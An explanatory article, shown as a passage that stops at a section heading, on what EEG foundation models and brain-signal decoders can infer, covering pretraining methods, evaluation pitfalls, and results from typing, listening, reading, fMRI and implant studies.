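# What large models trained on EEG and neural recordings can actually infer

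## Brain recordings, foundation models and four kinds of inference

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Neurologists use it to diagnose epilepsy, sleep laboratories use it to score sleep stages, and engineers use it in brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for a machine. Since the early 2020s, research groups have also built EEG foundation models, which are large neural networks pretrained on broad, mostly unlabelled archives of recordings and then adapted to many tasks. Some people fear these models, and some companies advertise them, as a step towards reading minds. Whether that description fits depends a good deal on what an EEG recording contains.

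### What the recordings measure

Neurons signal to one another with ionic currents, which create small voltage differences across the head. EEG electrodes measure these voltages from outside the skull, which weakens them badly. *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning*, a survey by Altaheri, Karray and colleagues (2025), reports that only about 5% of the original activity reaches the scalp. Research and clinical systems commonly have 21 to 64 electrodes and take between 128 and 1,000 readings per second from each. The resulting recording is a grid of numbers, with one row per electrode and one column per instant. It shows when something happened much more precisely than where. The electrodes also pick up signals from eye movements and from the muscles of the face and jaw, which can drown out those from the brain.

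Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic fields of the same activity with a scanner outside the head. The skull distorts magnetic fields less than voltages, so MEG locates activity better, but the person has to come to the scanner and keep still. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow, which lag behind the neural activity that causes them. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large-Scale Foundation Models and AI Systems for Neuroscience* that fMRI maps the whole brain in fine detail but on a scale of seconds, while EEG and MEG work in milliseconds. A person talking at an ordinary pace says several words in those seconds.

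Surgeons can also place electrodes on the surface of the brain or inside its tissue. These implanted electrodes bypass the skull and give a far cleaner signal from a small area. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Brain4FMs*, a benchmark of brain models, that only patients with a medical reason for the surgery have them. Yang and colleagues trace claims that AI can decode speech from the brain at near-conversational speed to laboratory work with implants, not to wearable devices.

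| Method | What it measures | Timing | Spatial detail | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltage at the scalp | Milliseconds | Coarse | Almost anyone, including at home |
| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | Milliseconds | Better than EEG | People who come to a scanner |
| fMRI | Blood flow | Seconds | Fine, across the whole brain | People who come to a scanner |
| Implanted electrodes | Voltage on or in the brain | Milliseconds | Very fine, near the electrodes only | Surgical patients |

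EEG is cheap and portable, so it makes up most of the large archives, but some models are pretrained on other kinds of recordings. Brant was pretrained on recordings from implanted electrodes, and BrainOmni was the first model pretrained on both EEG and MEG, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026).

### How an EEG foundation model is built

Older seizure-detection models were trained for that one purpose. Experts marked each stretch of recording as "seizure" or "non-seizure", and the model learned which patterns went with which label. According to *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), specialists may spend days going through recordings to extract seconds or minutes of relevant activity, and the finished model often needs extensive recalibration for a new user. Pretraining avoids the shortage of labels. Developers hide part of a recording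 and train a network to predict it from the rest, which requires no labels.

*REVE* (El Ouahidi, Lys and colleagues, 2025), the largest EEG pretraining effort as of May 2026, used 61,415 hours of EEG from 24,274 people and 92 datasets. About 82% of the hours came from clinical collections, including recordings of patients after cardiac arrest, and less than 1% came from brain-computer interface experiments. Most of the recordings have no record of what the person was perceiving or thinking, and the pretraining doesn't use this information where it exists.

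The team resampled everything to 200 readings per second, filtered out the slowest and fastest fluctuations, and cut each electrode's signal into one-second patches. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a position code, which combines the electrode's three coordinates on the head with the patch's place in time. The archive contained 396 different electrode names, and the position code lets one network accept any electrode layout.

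The training program then hides 55% of the patches, in blocks that span neighbouring electrodes and seconds. Adjacent patches are so similar that a network could fill scattered single gaps without learning much. The main part of the network, the encoder, processes only the visible patches. A smaller part, the decoder, predicts the hidden voltages, and the program adjusts both parts to reduce the average absolute difference between the predicted signal and the real one. Despite its name, the decoder has nothing to do with decoding thoughts. After pretraining, the developers discard it and keep the encoder.

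Other models vary the task. *CBraMod* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) cuts a 30-second sample from 19 electrodes into 570 patches, hides half and trains the network to rebuild them. Jiang, Zhao and Lu (2024), in *Large Brain Model for Learning Generic Representations with Tremendous EEG Data*, could not train a network to rebuild raw EEG because the signal is so noisy that training never converged. They first trained a tokenizer on each patch's frequency content instead of its raw waveform. The tokenizer assigns each patch to the nearest entry in a codebook. Their model, LaBraM, then predicts the codebook entry of each hidden patch, much as a language model predicts a missing word.

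Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same recording and dissimilar outputs for different recordings, with no reconstruction. The 2023 paper *BIOT* introduced a contrastive model for signals with differing channels and lengths.

Zare (2026) compared these models in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* and counted their parameters, the adjustable numbers inside each network. The table also lists the other released sizes of LaBraM and REVE.

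| Model | Parameters | Pretraining data | Training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOT | 3.2 million | Six EEG datasets | Contrast, plus multitask training |
| CBraMod | 4.9 million | Over 9,000 hours from Temple University Hospital | Rebuild hidden patches |
| LaBraM | 5.8 million (larger versions: 46 and 369 million) | About 2,500 hours from some 20 datasets | Predict the codes of hidden patches |
| REVE | 69 million (other versions: 12 and 408 million) | 61,415 hours from 24,274 people | Rebuild hidden patches |

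These networks are small by the standards of current language models and cheap to train. *EEGDash Corpus* (2026) retrained the 69-million-parameter REVE from scratch on a public corpus in 23.5 hours, using 16 graphics processors. A university department or a modest company could do the same.

### What comes out, and how people read it

The finished encoder turns a stretch of recording into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. *Spectral Considerations on Unsupervised Time-domain EEG Representation Learning with Deep Networks* (2026) used REVE to turn two-second stretches from 19 electrodes, or 7,600 voltages at 200 readings per second, into 512 numbers. No single number stands for sleepiness or sadness. The length of the list is partly up to the user. Zare averaged REVE's output down to 512 numbers for one task and kept 38,912 for another by leaving every electrode and second separate.

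Getting an answer from an embedding requires labelled examples, whose answers are already known. The lighter method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the embeddings while the encoder stays frozen. The heavier method is fine-tuning, which continues training the encoder on the labelled examples. El Ouahidi and colleagues do both, training the probe first and then unfreezing the network.

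A successful linear probe shows that the information was already in the embedding and easy to extract. Success after fine-tuning shows less about the pretraining, because the model may have learned the task from the new labels. In *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski (2026) therefore keep their encoders frozen. They also compare each encoder with an untrained copy of the same architecture, because even a network with random weights passes on some of its input in usable form.

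To test what a network learns from gap-filling, they also pretrained a small REVE on scrambled recordings. The scrambling preserved the strength of each brain rhythm and the phase relations between electrodes, but it destroyed the shapes of the waves and the timing of events. This network rebuilt hidden patches of ordinary EEG almost as well as one trained on ordinary EEG, and its embeddings did equally well, on average, across six test tasks. When they trained a conventional supervised network directly on the scrambled signals, its sleep staging was barely worse, but its detection of event-related potentials, the brief responses to single events, fell to chance. So a model can become good at filling gaps while learning little beyond rhythms, which are a good guide to whether someone is asleep but probably a much poorer guide to which word they just heard.

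### Per-person decoders are a different thing

Most of the striking demonstrations of "mind reading" come from per-person decoders, models trained or calibrated on many hours of one person's recordings to recover what that person perceives, says or types. During these recordings, the researchers know the right answer at each moment because they chose the story the volunteer heard or the sentence the volunteer typed, so the decoder can learn how that person's brain activity corresponds to those words. Many decoders also use a language model, whose estimates of what people are likely to say (the language prior) help turn a weak signal into a fluent sentence.

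An EEG foundation model differs from a language decoder in nearly every respect. It is pretrained on recordings from thousands of people, without paired words, and it outputs an embedding. People tend to confuse the two in public debate, imagining a product that works on strangers like the foundation model and recovers words like the decoder. A decoder that learns to paraphrase stories from a volunteer's many hours in a scanner is no evidence of what a headband could extract from a passer-by. A foundation model's ability to stage strangers' sleep also doesn't show that anyone can recover their sentences.

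The gap could narrow. Hanley and colleagues expect pretrained models to adapt to a new person or task with a handful of labelled examples, or none, and they cite early results in which such models perform about as well as purpose-built ones. Yang and colleagues call such abilities "largely aspirational" in clinical neuroscience. The disagreement matters because long calibration, which requires the person's cooperation, is currently one of the main obstacles to decoding someone's words against their will.

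### Content, state, trait and identity

"Reading the mind" covers claims that need quite different evidence, and it helps to sort them into four kinds.

Content inference means inferring what someone perceives, says or thinks. In one test in the REVE paper, the model had to identify which of five phrases ("hello", "help me", "stop", "thank you", "yes") a volunteer was silently imagining. Transcribing free speech is content inference too, but it is far harder than picking from a known list. Recovering a story someone is hearing is also a weaker achievement than recovering a thought they have chosen not to voice.

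State is a passing condition such as sleepiness or stress, and its labels should be treated with caution. One widely used dataset holds recordings of 36 people, labelled by whether they were doing mental arithmetic. El Ouahidi and colleagues list the task as detecting mental stress, and Shen and colleagues list the dataset under mental workload, but the recordings can show only whether a person was doing arithmetic.

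A trait is a lasting characteristic, such as age, a diagnosis or temperament. Every second of a person's recording carries the same label, so the evidence grows with the number of people and hardly at all with the number of hours. Traits can be hard to separate from states, as with epilepsy, which is a trait, and the seizures it causes, which are states.

Identity inference means working out whose recording it is. Singling out means telling one person's recording apart from everyone else's, without necessarily knowing who the person is. Re-identification means attaching a name to a recording whose name has been removed, and an attacker needs a reference set of recordings from known people to match it against. Identity inference therefore doesn't need labels for moods or illnesses, and embeddings contain a good deal of information about identity.

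### How researchers score an inference

Plain accuracy misleads when one answer is much more common than the others. If people are awake in 90% of the test clips, a program that always answers "awake" is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each class, so this program scores 50%, because it gets all of the waking clips right and none of the sleeping ones. A score of 50% is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question, but it is well above the 11% expected from guessing among nine emotions.

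AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. It is useful for comparing classifiers, but it does not measure how many people a classifier would wrongly flag. A screening tool that catches 90% of people with a condition and clears 90% of those without it has a high AUROC. If ten of 1,000 employees have the condition, the tool would flag nine of them, along with 99 who don't have it.

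The usual measure for decoded text is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or added words divided by the number of words in the true text. If someone says "I would like some water" and the decoder outputs "I would like water now", one word is missing and one is extra, so the rate is two in five, or 40%. The rate can exceed 100% when a decoder adds many words. Fluency does not lower the rate, which is useful because a language prior can make a wrong sentence read well.

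These numbers mean little unless we know whether the people in the test data also appear in the training data. In a subject-disjoint test, none of them do. A random split of the clips puts clips of the same person on both sides. The depression dataset in the REVE paper, for example, has 7,143 five-second clips from 64 people. After a random split, a classifier could learn to recognise each person and give the diagnosis that went with that person in training. This would be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in one dataset but isn't the thing the label names, and the score would drop sharply on new patients. El Ouahidi and colleagues avoid this by testing on ten people kept out of the training data.

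The difference can be large. In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026), REVE reached a balanced accuracy of 95.36% within subjects and 67.33% across subjects on the mental-arithmetic recordings, where guessing gives 50%. But on KUL-AAD, a test of auditory attention, the same model scored about 60% both ways, so one has to check the split each time.

Splits can differ even within one paper. In the REVE paper, the emotion test is subject-disjoint, with people 1 to 80 used for training, 81 to 100 for tuning and 101 to 123 for testing. The imagined-speech test uses the same 15 volunteers throughout. Each repeated every phrase 80 times, and the official split assigns 60 repetitions to training, 10 to tuning and 10 to testing. A good score on this test shows that a model can classify the imagined phrases of people it has trained on, as a per-person decoder does, but not whether it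 could do so for someone new.

The stress test in the REVE paper is subject-disjoint, meaning nobody in the test group is also in the training data, but this does not make up for testing on only four people.

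## Decoding experiments with recordings from outside the skull

Most studies that decode words or pictures from recordings made outside the skull train a separate decoder for each healthy volunteer and test it on that same person. Within those limits, a few results are impressive, but others have turned out to depend little on the brain signal.

### Typing

The best results come from people who are typing. For *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), Lévy, Zhang and colleagues at Meta recorded 35 volunteers, 20 with MEG and 20 with EEG (five did both). Each volunteer read a short Spanish sentence word by word on a screen, held it in memory and typed it without seeing the result. A companion paper, *From Thought to Action* (2025), reports that the team accepted only native speakers who could type dictation with more than 80% accuracy while a cardboard box covered the keyboard. It also reports that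 during typing the screen showed only a small black square, which turned slightly with each keystroke so that the volunteers had little reason to move their eyes.

The Brain2Qwerty decoder works in three stages. One network takes half a second of signal around each keystroke and estimates which key the person pressed. A second network revises the estimates using the whole sentence. A language model trained on ordinary text then corrects the letters.

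The team measured the character error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added letters. In the preprint, the rate with MEG averaged 32%, ranging from 19% for the best typist to 45% for the worst. With EEG it averaged 67%, and was 61% even for the best typist recorded that way. The version published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026 has 29% for MEG and 65% for EEG, according to The Decoder's article *Meta's Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text AI Is Closing the Gap with Surgical Implants*. The gap matters more here than the MEG score because most foundation models learn from EEG, and headbands record it. From EEG, a simple linear classifier found the right key 16% of the time, against a chance level of 14%.

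Brain2Qwerty mostly recovers finger movements. It tended to confuse keys that were close together on the keyboard, and its internal representations of the keys separated cleanly by hand. It decoded words missing from the training sentences much less accurately, with a character error rate of 68%. The brain signal does contribute, though. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) replaced the MEG with artificial signals cut at the same keystroke times, and balanced accuracy on single characters fell from 34.9% to 6.8% (chance is 3.45%).

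For *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) collected far more data than for the first version of Brain2Qwerty. Nine people spent ten hours each in the MEG scanner and typed a total of 22,000 English sentences. Brain2Qwerty v2 finds the characters in a continuous stretch of signal without needing to know when each keystroke happened, groups them into words and passes the result to a large language model that the team had fine-tuned to repair such sentences. The average word error rate was 39%. For the best volunteer, according to The Decoder, it was 22%, with 28% of sentences entirely right and 47% containing at most one wrong word.

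Accounts conflict on whether v2 works in real time. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) calls it capable of "real-time sentence decoding", while The Next Web (2026) reports that it cannot work in real time. The paper's abstract uses "real-time" to describe the MEG recordings and does not give the speed of the output. Dropping the keystroke times removes one obstacle to live use, but The Decoder lists real-time operation among the things still missing. The last stage also corrects a string of characters that earlier stages must already have produced. The safest reading is that v2 decodes a sentence after the person has typed it.

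Speech researchers keep these results separate from their own. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), which describes a contest to decode heard words from MEG, notes that there is no clear path from typing decoders to patients who cannot move their fingers. There is also no clear path from typing decoders to mind reading, because v2 recovers a sentence that someone is typing, which a keystroke logger could recover much more easily.

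### Listening and silent reading

Scores are much lower when a person listens or reads, because there is no movement to decode. The early successes were matching tasks, in which the decoder needs a list of the possible clips in advance. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain, 2026) describes one by Défossez and colleagues (2023). Their decoder used MEG recordings to pick the right three-second speech clip out of more than a thousand up to 41% of the time. With EEG, the right clip was among the decoder's top ten choices only 17.7% of the time on one dataset and 25.7% on another.

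*Towards Decoding Individual Words from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) describes a decoder trained on recordings of 723 people who listened or read. The decoder takes a three-second window of signal from the start of each word and processes all the windows in a sentence together, which improved word recognition by about 50% over processing each window alone.

Jayalath and Parker Jones showed that a decoder can achieve most of this gain without brain signals. People say several words in three seconds, so the windows for neighbouring words share a stretch of recording, shifted by the time between the two words. A network can line up the shared stretch and work out the shift, which is roughly how long the first word lasted. "Hospital" takes longer to say than "the", so the duration alone narrows the choice. To test this, they trained versions of the decoder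 on artificial signals unrelated to the speech, cut at the true word times. The real recordings came from one person who listened to more than 80 hours of audiobooks, podcasts and sentences in an MEG scanner, and the task was to identify which of 50 common words the person was hearing.

| Input to the decoder | Balanced accuracy (guessing gives 2%) |
|---|---|
| MEG, whole sentence together | 22.3% |
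| Artificial signal, whole sentence together | 22.0% |
| Nothing but the intervals between words | 22.9% |
| MEG, each word alone | 9.5% |
| Artificial signal without shared stretches | 5.8% |

The last row is still above guessing, perhaps because a network that processes a whole sentence can learn which words tend to occur where. The effect held for 32 other people and in two other datasets. The original results also support it. Joint processing failed to help on only two of the nine datasets that d'Ascoli and colleagues used, and those were the only two that showed every word for the same length of time.

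Models cannot yet decode whole sentences of heard speech when the sentences are not repeated. The best word error rate reported for this task is 88%, according to *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026). *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, lists a study with ten hours of MEG per person that reached a character error rate of 65.8%, about the same as Brain2Qwerty's on EEG.

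Silent reading seems closer to private thought, and the largest EEG study of it appeared in August 2026. Marquardt and colleagues at the company nubrain used 19 dry electrodes to record one person reading Sherlock Holmes stories for 48.7 hours. The 240,141 words appeared one at a time, each for 0.5 to 0.9 seconds. The program changed the font, size, colour and spacing for every word, so that a word's appearance would reveal less about which word it was.

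In one study, researchers trained a network to map a short window of EEG to the embedding that a language model, Llama 3.1, gives the word on the screen. In the test, the decoder chose among 512 word presentations from unseen text and succeeded if the true word was in its top ten. The researchers then subtracted the success rate they got after shuffling which EEG belonged to which word. Across 576 versions of the decoder, the difference averaged 6.7 percentage points, was positive in every version, and reached 15.4 in the best. They treat these figures as upper bounds because they had no separate test set and took each score at its best point in training.

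Some of the apparent success came from cues other than the brain's response to the word being read. On a looser measure, which mixed words from different passages, the version with the most context gained 19.8 points. It kept 5.9 of those points when the team swapped in EEG from another word in the same passage, so that part reflected which passage the person was reading. On the stricter measure, a word's position within the passage accounted for 2.7 of the 7.8 points without any EEG. Removing the four electrodes nearest the visual areas reduced the gain by about a third, so the decoder may also have relied partly on the brain's response to the shape of a word. Even so, EEG does carry some information about the word being read. Decoding it took almost 50 hours of one person's time, with words appearing on a schedule the decoder knew and a list of words for it to choose from.

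### Stories inside an MRI scanner

Functional MRI is too slow to follow single words, so a decoder has to aim for the gist. Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Reconstruction of Continuous Language from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, had three volunteers each listen to 16 hours of stories in the scanner. For each person they built a model that predicts the brain's response to any sequence of words. To decode a new story, the program uses a language model to propose continuations, predicts the scan each would produce with the response model, and keeps the candidates whose predicted scans best match the real one.

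The output is a loose paraphrase. When a volunteer heard a speaker say she didn't have her driver's licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about someone who had not started learning to drive. Its word error rate was between 92 and 94%, but its output matched the meaning better than chance for most of each story. According to *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, volunteers also imagined telling one of five short stories, and the researchers could identify which one from the output. The decoder also gave rough descriptions of silent films.

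Tang and colleagues tested whether decoding worked without a person's cooperation. They applied decoders trained on other people's scans, which did barely better than chance. Then they played a story and asked the volunteers to resist decoding by counting in sevens, naming and picturing animals, or silently telling themselves a different story. Naming animals and telling another story made the decoding significantly worse. So in 2023 a person had to cooperate both while the researchers trained the decoder and while they used it. The evidence comes from three willing people who had been told how to resist and had no reason to tire of resisting. The team warned that later decoders might not need cooperation at either stage, and that someone could misuse an inaccurate decoding by treating it as true.

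Decoding the gist of what a person hears no longer requires hours of calibration with that person listening to stories. In *Semantic Language Decoding across Participants and Stimulus Modalities* (2025), Tang and Huth trained decoders on a few people, then transferred them to a new person by aligning the two sets of brain responses. This took a little over an hour of scanning, which the new person could spend watching silent films, and the output was still related to the meaning of what they later heard. The person has to lie still in the scanner and pay attention for that hour, so this would be hard to do covertly.

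### Pictures

Image reconstruction follows the same plan, with an image generator in place of the language model. Much of the fMRI work uses the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each spent up to 40 hours in a powerful scanner looking at thousands of photographs. *MindEye2* (Scotti and colleagues, 2024) pretrains on data from seven of these people and adapts to the eighth with one hour of scans. Its pictures often show recognisably the same kind of scene as the photograph the person saw.

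*ENIGMA* (2026) uses EEG to reconstruct images that people have seen, and it adapts to a new person with as little as 15 minutes of data, far less than the language decoders need. One of its benchmarks, THINGS-EEG2, contains recordings from ten people who watched rapid streams of pictures. Each of the 200 test images appeared 80 times, and decoders tested on this benchmark usually use the average of those responses. Averaging removes much of the noise and is fair for a laboratory comparison, but a decoder used outside the laboratory would not have 80 responses to the same image.

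The sharpness of a reconstructed picture is poor evidence of how much came from the brain. Even if the signal shows only that the volunteer saw an animal outdoors, a generator can produce a detailed dog on a lawn. Shirakawa and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Reconstruction from Brain Activity*, found that methods that did well on the Natural Scenes Dataset did much worse on a dataset whose test pictures differed more from the training pictures. The photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset fall into a few dozen groups that appear in both the training and test sets, so a decoder can score well by identifying the group and leaving the details to the generator. In all of these experiments, the volunteers were also looking at the pictures while their brain activity was recorded.

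### What the language model adds

A language model does for text what the generator does for pictures, and its contribution is easier to measure. Bayes' rule gives the way to combine the two sources of evidence:

P(words given the signal) is proportional to P(signal given the words) × P(words)

The first factor on the right is how well the recording fits a candidate. The second is the language prior, which is how likely the candidate was before the recording. With two candidates, the odds after the recording are the prior odds times the ratio of how well the recording fits each one.

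Suppose someone hears "The nurse brought him a glass of wine" and the decoder is working on the last word. The brain signal favours "wine" over "water" by 3 to 1, which is decent evidence for one moment of MEG. The language model, which has processed many sentences about nurses, favours "water" by 20 to 1. The combined odds on "wine" are 3 × 1/20, or 3 to 20, so the decoder gives "wine" a probability of about 13% and outputs "The nurse brought him a glass of water". The sentence is fluent but wrong, even though the signal favoured the right word, and a reader can't tell it from a correct decoding. Errors like this replace surprising content with expected content, and the surprising content is usually what someone trying to read another person's mind would want.

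More signal can overcome the prior. If three independent responses each favoured "wine" by 3 to 1, together they would favour it by 27 to 1, just enough to outweigh a 20 to 1 prior against it. Jayalath and Parker Jones used this in a decoder called SimpleB2T, which handles each word separately and so cannot exploit word durations. It scores a candidate sentence by summing how well each word fits the signal, then adding the logarithm of the language model's probability multiplied by a weight, which is Bayes' rule in logarithms with an adjustable prior. The best weight on their practice sentences was 1.5 with one brain response per word and 0.5 with five.

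Researchers tested a decoder combining MEG and a language model on 100 short requests that a hospital patient might make, assembled from separate recordings of the individual words. The word error rate was 73.8% with the language model alone, 74.3% with the brain signal alone (using five responses per word), and 36.6% with both. It rose to 88.3% when the team shuffled the brain data so that each response went with the wrong word, and to 97.1% when they replaced the MEG data with noise. These controls make the result fairly convincing, since the improvement depends on matching each word with the right brain response.

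Still, the conditions favored the decoder. It was given the start time of each word, the number of words in the sentence, and a list of 92 words that included every word used. The researchers had also told the language model in its prompt that a patient was making a short request to hospital staff. With a generic prompt, the error rate was 55.2%, almost 19 points higher. With one response per word instead of five, it was 65.6%. The volunteer was listening to speech throughout.

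Brain2Qwerty shows that a language model's prior can both correct errors and introduce them. One typist in the first study meant to write "el beneficio supera los riesgos" (the benefit outweighs the risks) but typed "ek benefucui syoera kis ruesgis", and the decoder returned the intended sentence. In v2, according to the news site The Decoder, the fine-tuned language model cut the word error rate from 55% to 39% but raised the character error rate from 28% to 31%. For the volunteer with the weakest results, it turned "cars are not allowed on this road" into "had she not fallen down the stairs". An ordinary spelling corrector would have left garbled letters, which a reader could at least recognize as an error.

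### Decoders that do as well on noise

A decoder's entire result can also come from its language prior. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined a family of decoders that translate EEG into free text. The data came from ZuCo, a public collection of EEG and eye-tracking recordings of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. The team trained each model once on the EEG and once on random numbers, then tested each version on both. They scored every model both when it wrote a sentence on its own and under teacher forcing, where the program supplies the true previous words before the model predicts each new one. Earlier studies had used teacher forcing.

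The table gives the results for BART, the language model in the original system. BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of output words that also occur in the true text. Higher BLEU-1 scores and lower word error rates are better.

| Trained on | Tested on | BLEU-1, writing alone | BLEU-1, given true words | Word error, writing alone | Word error, given true words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.7 | 39.3 | 108.4% | 78.1% |
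| EEG | Noise | 13.9 | 39.3 | 108.3% | 78.1% |
| Noise | EEG | 14.1 | 39.7 | 111.0% | 78.1% |
| Noise | Noise | 14.2 | 39.7 | 111.0% | 78.1% |

A model that had never received EEG did as well as one trained on it. T5, another of the language models, scored slightly higher on EEG than on noise when writing alone (16.6 against 15.5), but this difference disappeared when the program supplied the true words.

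Supplying the true previous words raises the score because it gives the model most of the answer. After "a cup of", a language model will propose "tea" or "coffee" without any brain data. Teacher forcing also corrects every error before the next guess. If the model writes "film" where the text had "novel", the program puts "novel" back, whereas a model that writes alone has to continue from its own mistakes. Without this help, the BART model's output for a sentence from a lukewarm film review was a sentence about a man winning a seat in the US House of Representatives in 1946. Teacher forcing is a sensible way to train a language model, but someone trying to decode a person's thoughts would not have the true previous words.

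*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, July 2026) repeated the comparison with eight models, including the EEG foundation model EEGPT. On the ZuCo benchmark, none scored distinguishably better on EEG than on noise. The team blamed the benchmark because its volunteers almost never read the same sentence twice, while EEG drifts from day to day with attention, fatigue and electrode placement. They built a new benchmark, COFETT, in response.

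One team recruited seven volunteers, gave them meditation training and kept the two who did best on a test of attention. These two wore a 128-electrode cap for eight days. In each trial they read a Chinese sentence word by word, then silently recalled it as if about to say it. Over the last four days they went through the same set of sentences 16 times. The team no longer required the model to produce text and instead measured the correlation between an embedding of the EEG and an embedding of the sentence. EEGPT reached a correlation of 0.17 on the recordings and about 0.07 on noise.

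This difference is real but small. EEGNet, a compact conventional network, reached 0.16, so pretraining added almost nothing. When the models had to write sentences on this benchmark, they again scored about the same on EEG as on noise (16.2 and 16.0 on BLEU-1 for EEGPT). In the team's scaling tests, the test recordings were the 15th and 16th recalls of the sentences, and adding sentences from outside that set to the training data did not help. The decoder was recognising a familiar sentence in a person who had read it seconds earlier. The person and the time of recording also affected the raw signals far more than the sentence did. Two recordings of the same person on the same day were 21.7% similar if the sentence was the same and 21.5% if it was different, while recordings of different people were 14 to 15% similar.

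### Why nobody trains on thoughts

Experiments use typing, listening, reading and looking at pictures as stand-ins for inner monologue. To decode inner monologue itself, researchers would ideally train a model on recordings paired with transcripts of what the person was thinking. Marquardt and colleagues argue that nobody can collect such data, because producing the transcripts would require a decoder that already works.

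Two kinds of experiment try to get round this. In the first, people think freely and report their thoughts afterwards. The thoughts are their own, but the timing is lost. Someone may truthfully report having thought about a holiday without knowing whether the thought came half a second or two seconds earlier, while the useful features of EEG last tens of milliseconds. In the second, researchers cue a person to imagine a given word at a given moment. This fixes the timing, but the recording then includes the brain's response to the cue. That is also a concern for COFETT, where the recall came straight after the reading. In both kinds of experiment, the trials are slow and dull, people's minds wander, and researchers have no objective way to check whether somebody really imagined the word.

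Csaky and colleagues (2025), as Marquardt and colleagues summarise the study, recorded a large amount of EEG and MEG from one person, using just five words. When the person read a word silently, decoders identified it 30 to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The signal came mostly from visual areas about 150 milliseconds after the word appeared. When the person imagined the words, whether on cue or freely, every decoding method the team tried performed essentially at chance.

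Inner speech can be decoded from electrodes inside the skull. From outside, with current data, decoding has succeeded only for what volunteers see, hear or do with their fingers. The nearest exception is the fMRI decoder of Tang and colleagues, whose output let the researchers tell which of five known stories a volunteer was imagining. When someone has a private thought they have chosen not to express, researchers don't know when it occurs and have no list of candidates. They also have no second recording to average with, whereas SimpleB2T's best score required five separate responses to every word.

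### What more data buys

Decoding improved with more recording in almost every study that varied the amount. When Marquardt and colleagues increased the training data for their silent-reading decoder from a tenth of the runs to all of them, the advantage over shuffled EEG rose from 5.0 to 10.1 points for the version without context, with no sign of levelling off. They also cite Sato and colleagues (2024), who recorded one person reading aloud for 175 hours. An EEG decoder trained on all of those hours picked the right segment out of 512 almost half the time, but with about three hours, which is typical of the field, the score fell to roughly what earlier studies had reported. Reading aloud also produces face and jaw muscle activity that shows up in EEG, so the decoder may have relied partly on that.

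These gains are log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in data adds about the same amount. They are therefore easy to extrapolate, but each further gain requires much more data. If the trend for silent reading held, about 490 hours of EEG would bring the advantage to 15 points, and one person recording for an hour and a half a day would need almost a year to produce that much. Zhang, Bao and colleagues made a similar projection for recalled sentences. They estimate that matching the similarity between translations of a sentence, as measured by language models, would require a volunteer to repeat each sentence about 700 times, producing about 40 times as much data as they had. Their estimate assumes a straight line from a handful of points, and they note that noise in EEG limits the achievable result however much data is collected.

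A trend measured on one task is also weak evidence about another. More typing data should produce a better typing decoder, but it may not help decode imagined speech. Csaky and colleagues could not test for transfer from reading to imagining, because they had no working decoder of imagined words.

The case for sharing data between people is stronger. *Text Without Typing*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the first stage of Brain2Qwerty v2 had a character error rate of roughly 50% with 20 hours of recordings and 25% with 90 hours, the full set from all nine volunteers. The median word error rate was 66.5% when the team trained on one volunteer at a time and 47.8% when they trained on everyone together. Some of what the network learns about typing therefore carries over from one brain to another, much as Tang and Huth found for stories in the MRI scanner. Pooling data could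 eventually shorten calibration, but the same nine volunteers supplied the training data and the test sentences, so their scores do not measure how well v2 would work on a new person.

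## Case studies of people with brain implants

The most accurate decoding of words comes from people with electrodes inside their heads. A scalp electrode picks up the averaged activity of enormous numbers of neurons. Most of the studies below used arrays about three millimetres square, each with 64 fine needles that reach 1.5 millimetres into the cortex. Each needle records the electrical spikes of one or a few neurons, and software counts these every 10 to 20 milliseconds. If one neuron fires more for "b" and its neighbour more for "m", an array can detect the difference, which is lost in the average at the scalp. According to *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), decoding improves with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so each added electrode helps less than the one before.

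Surgeons usually place the arrays in the motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles, so the decoders mostly work from commands to the lips, tongue or fingers. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* counted roughly 90 people in two decades who had received an implant to control a computer, a robotic arm or a synthetic voice. As of November 2025, no such device had been approved for general clinical use. Most of the results below come from five volunteers in BrainGate2, a US clinical trial for people with paralysis. Three of them have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles.

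| Volunteer | Cause of paralysis | Electrodes | Part in the work below |
|---|---|---|---|
| T12 | ALS | 256 | Imagined speech, data for pretrained models |
| T15 | ALS | 256 | Attempted speech at home, imagined speech, data for pretrained models |
| T16 | Stroke | 256 | Imagined speech |
| T17 | ALS | 384 | Typing, imagined single words |
| T18 | Spinal cord injury | 384 | Typing |

### Attempted speech

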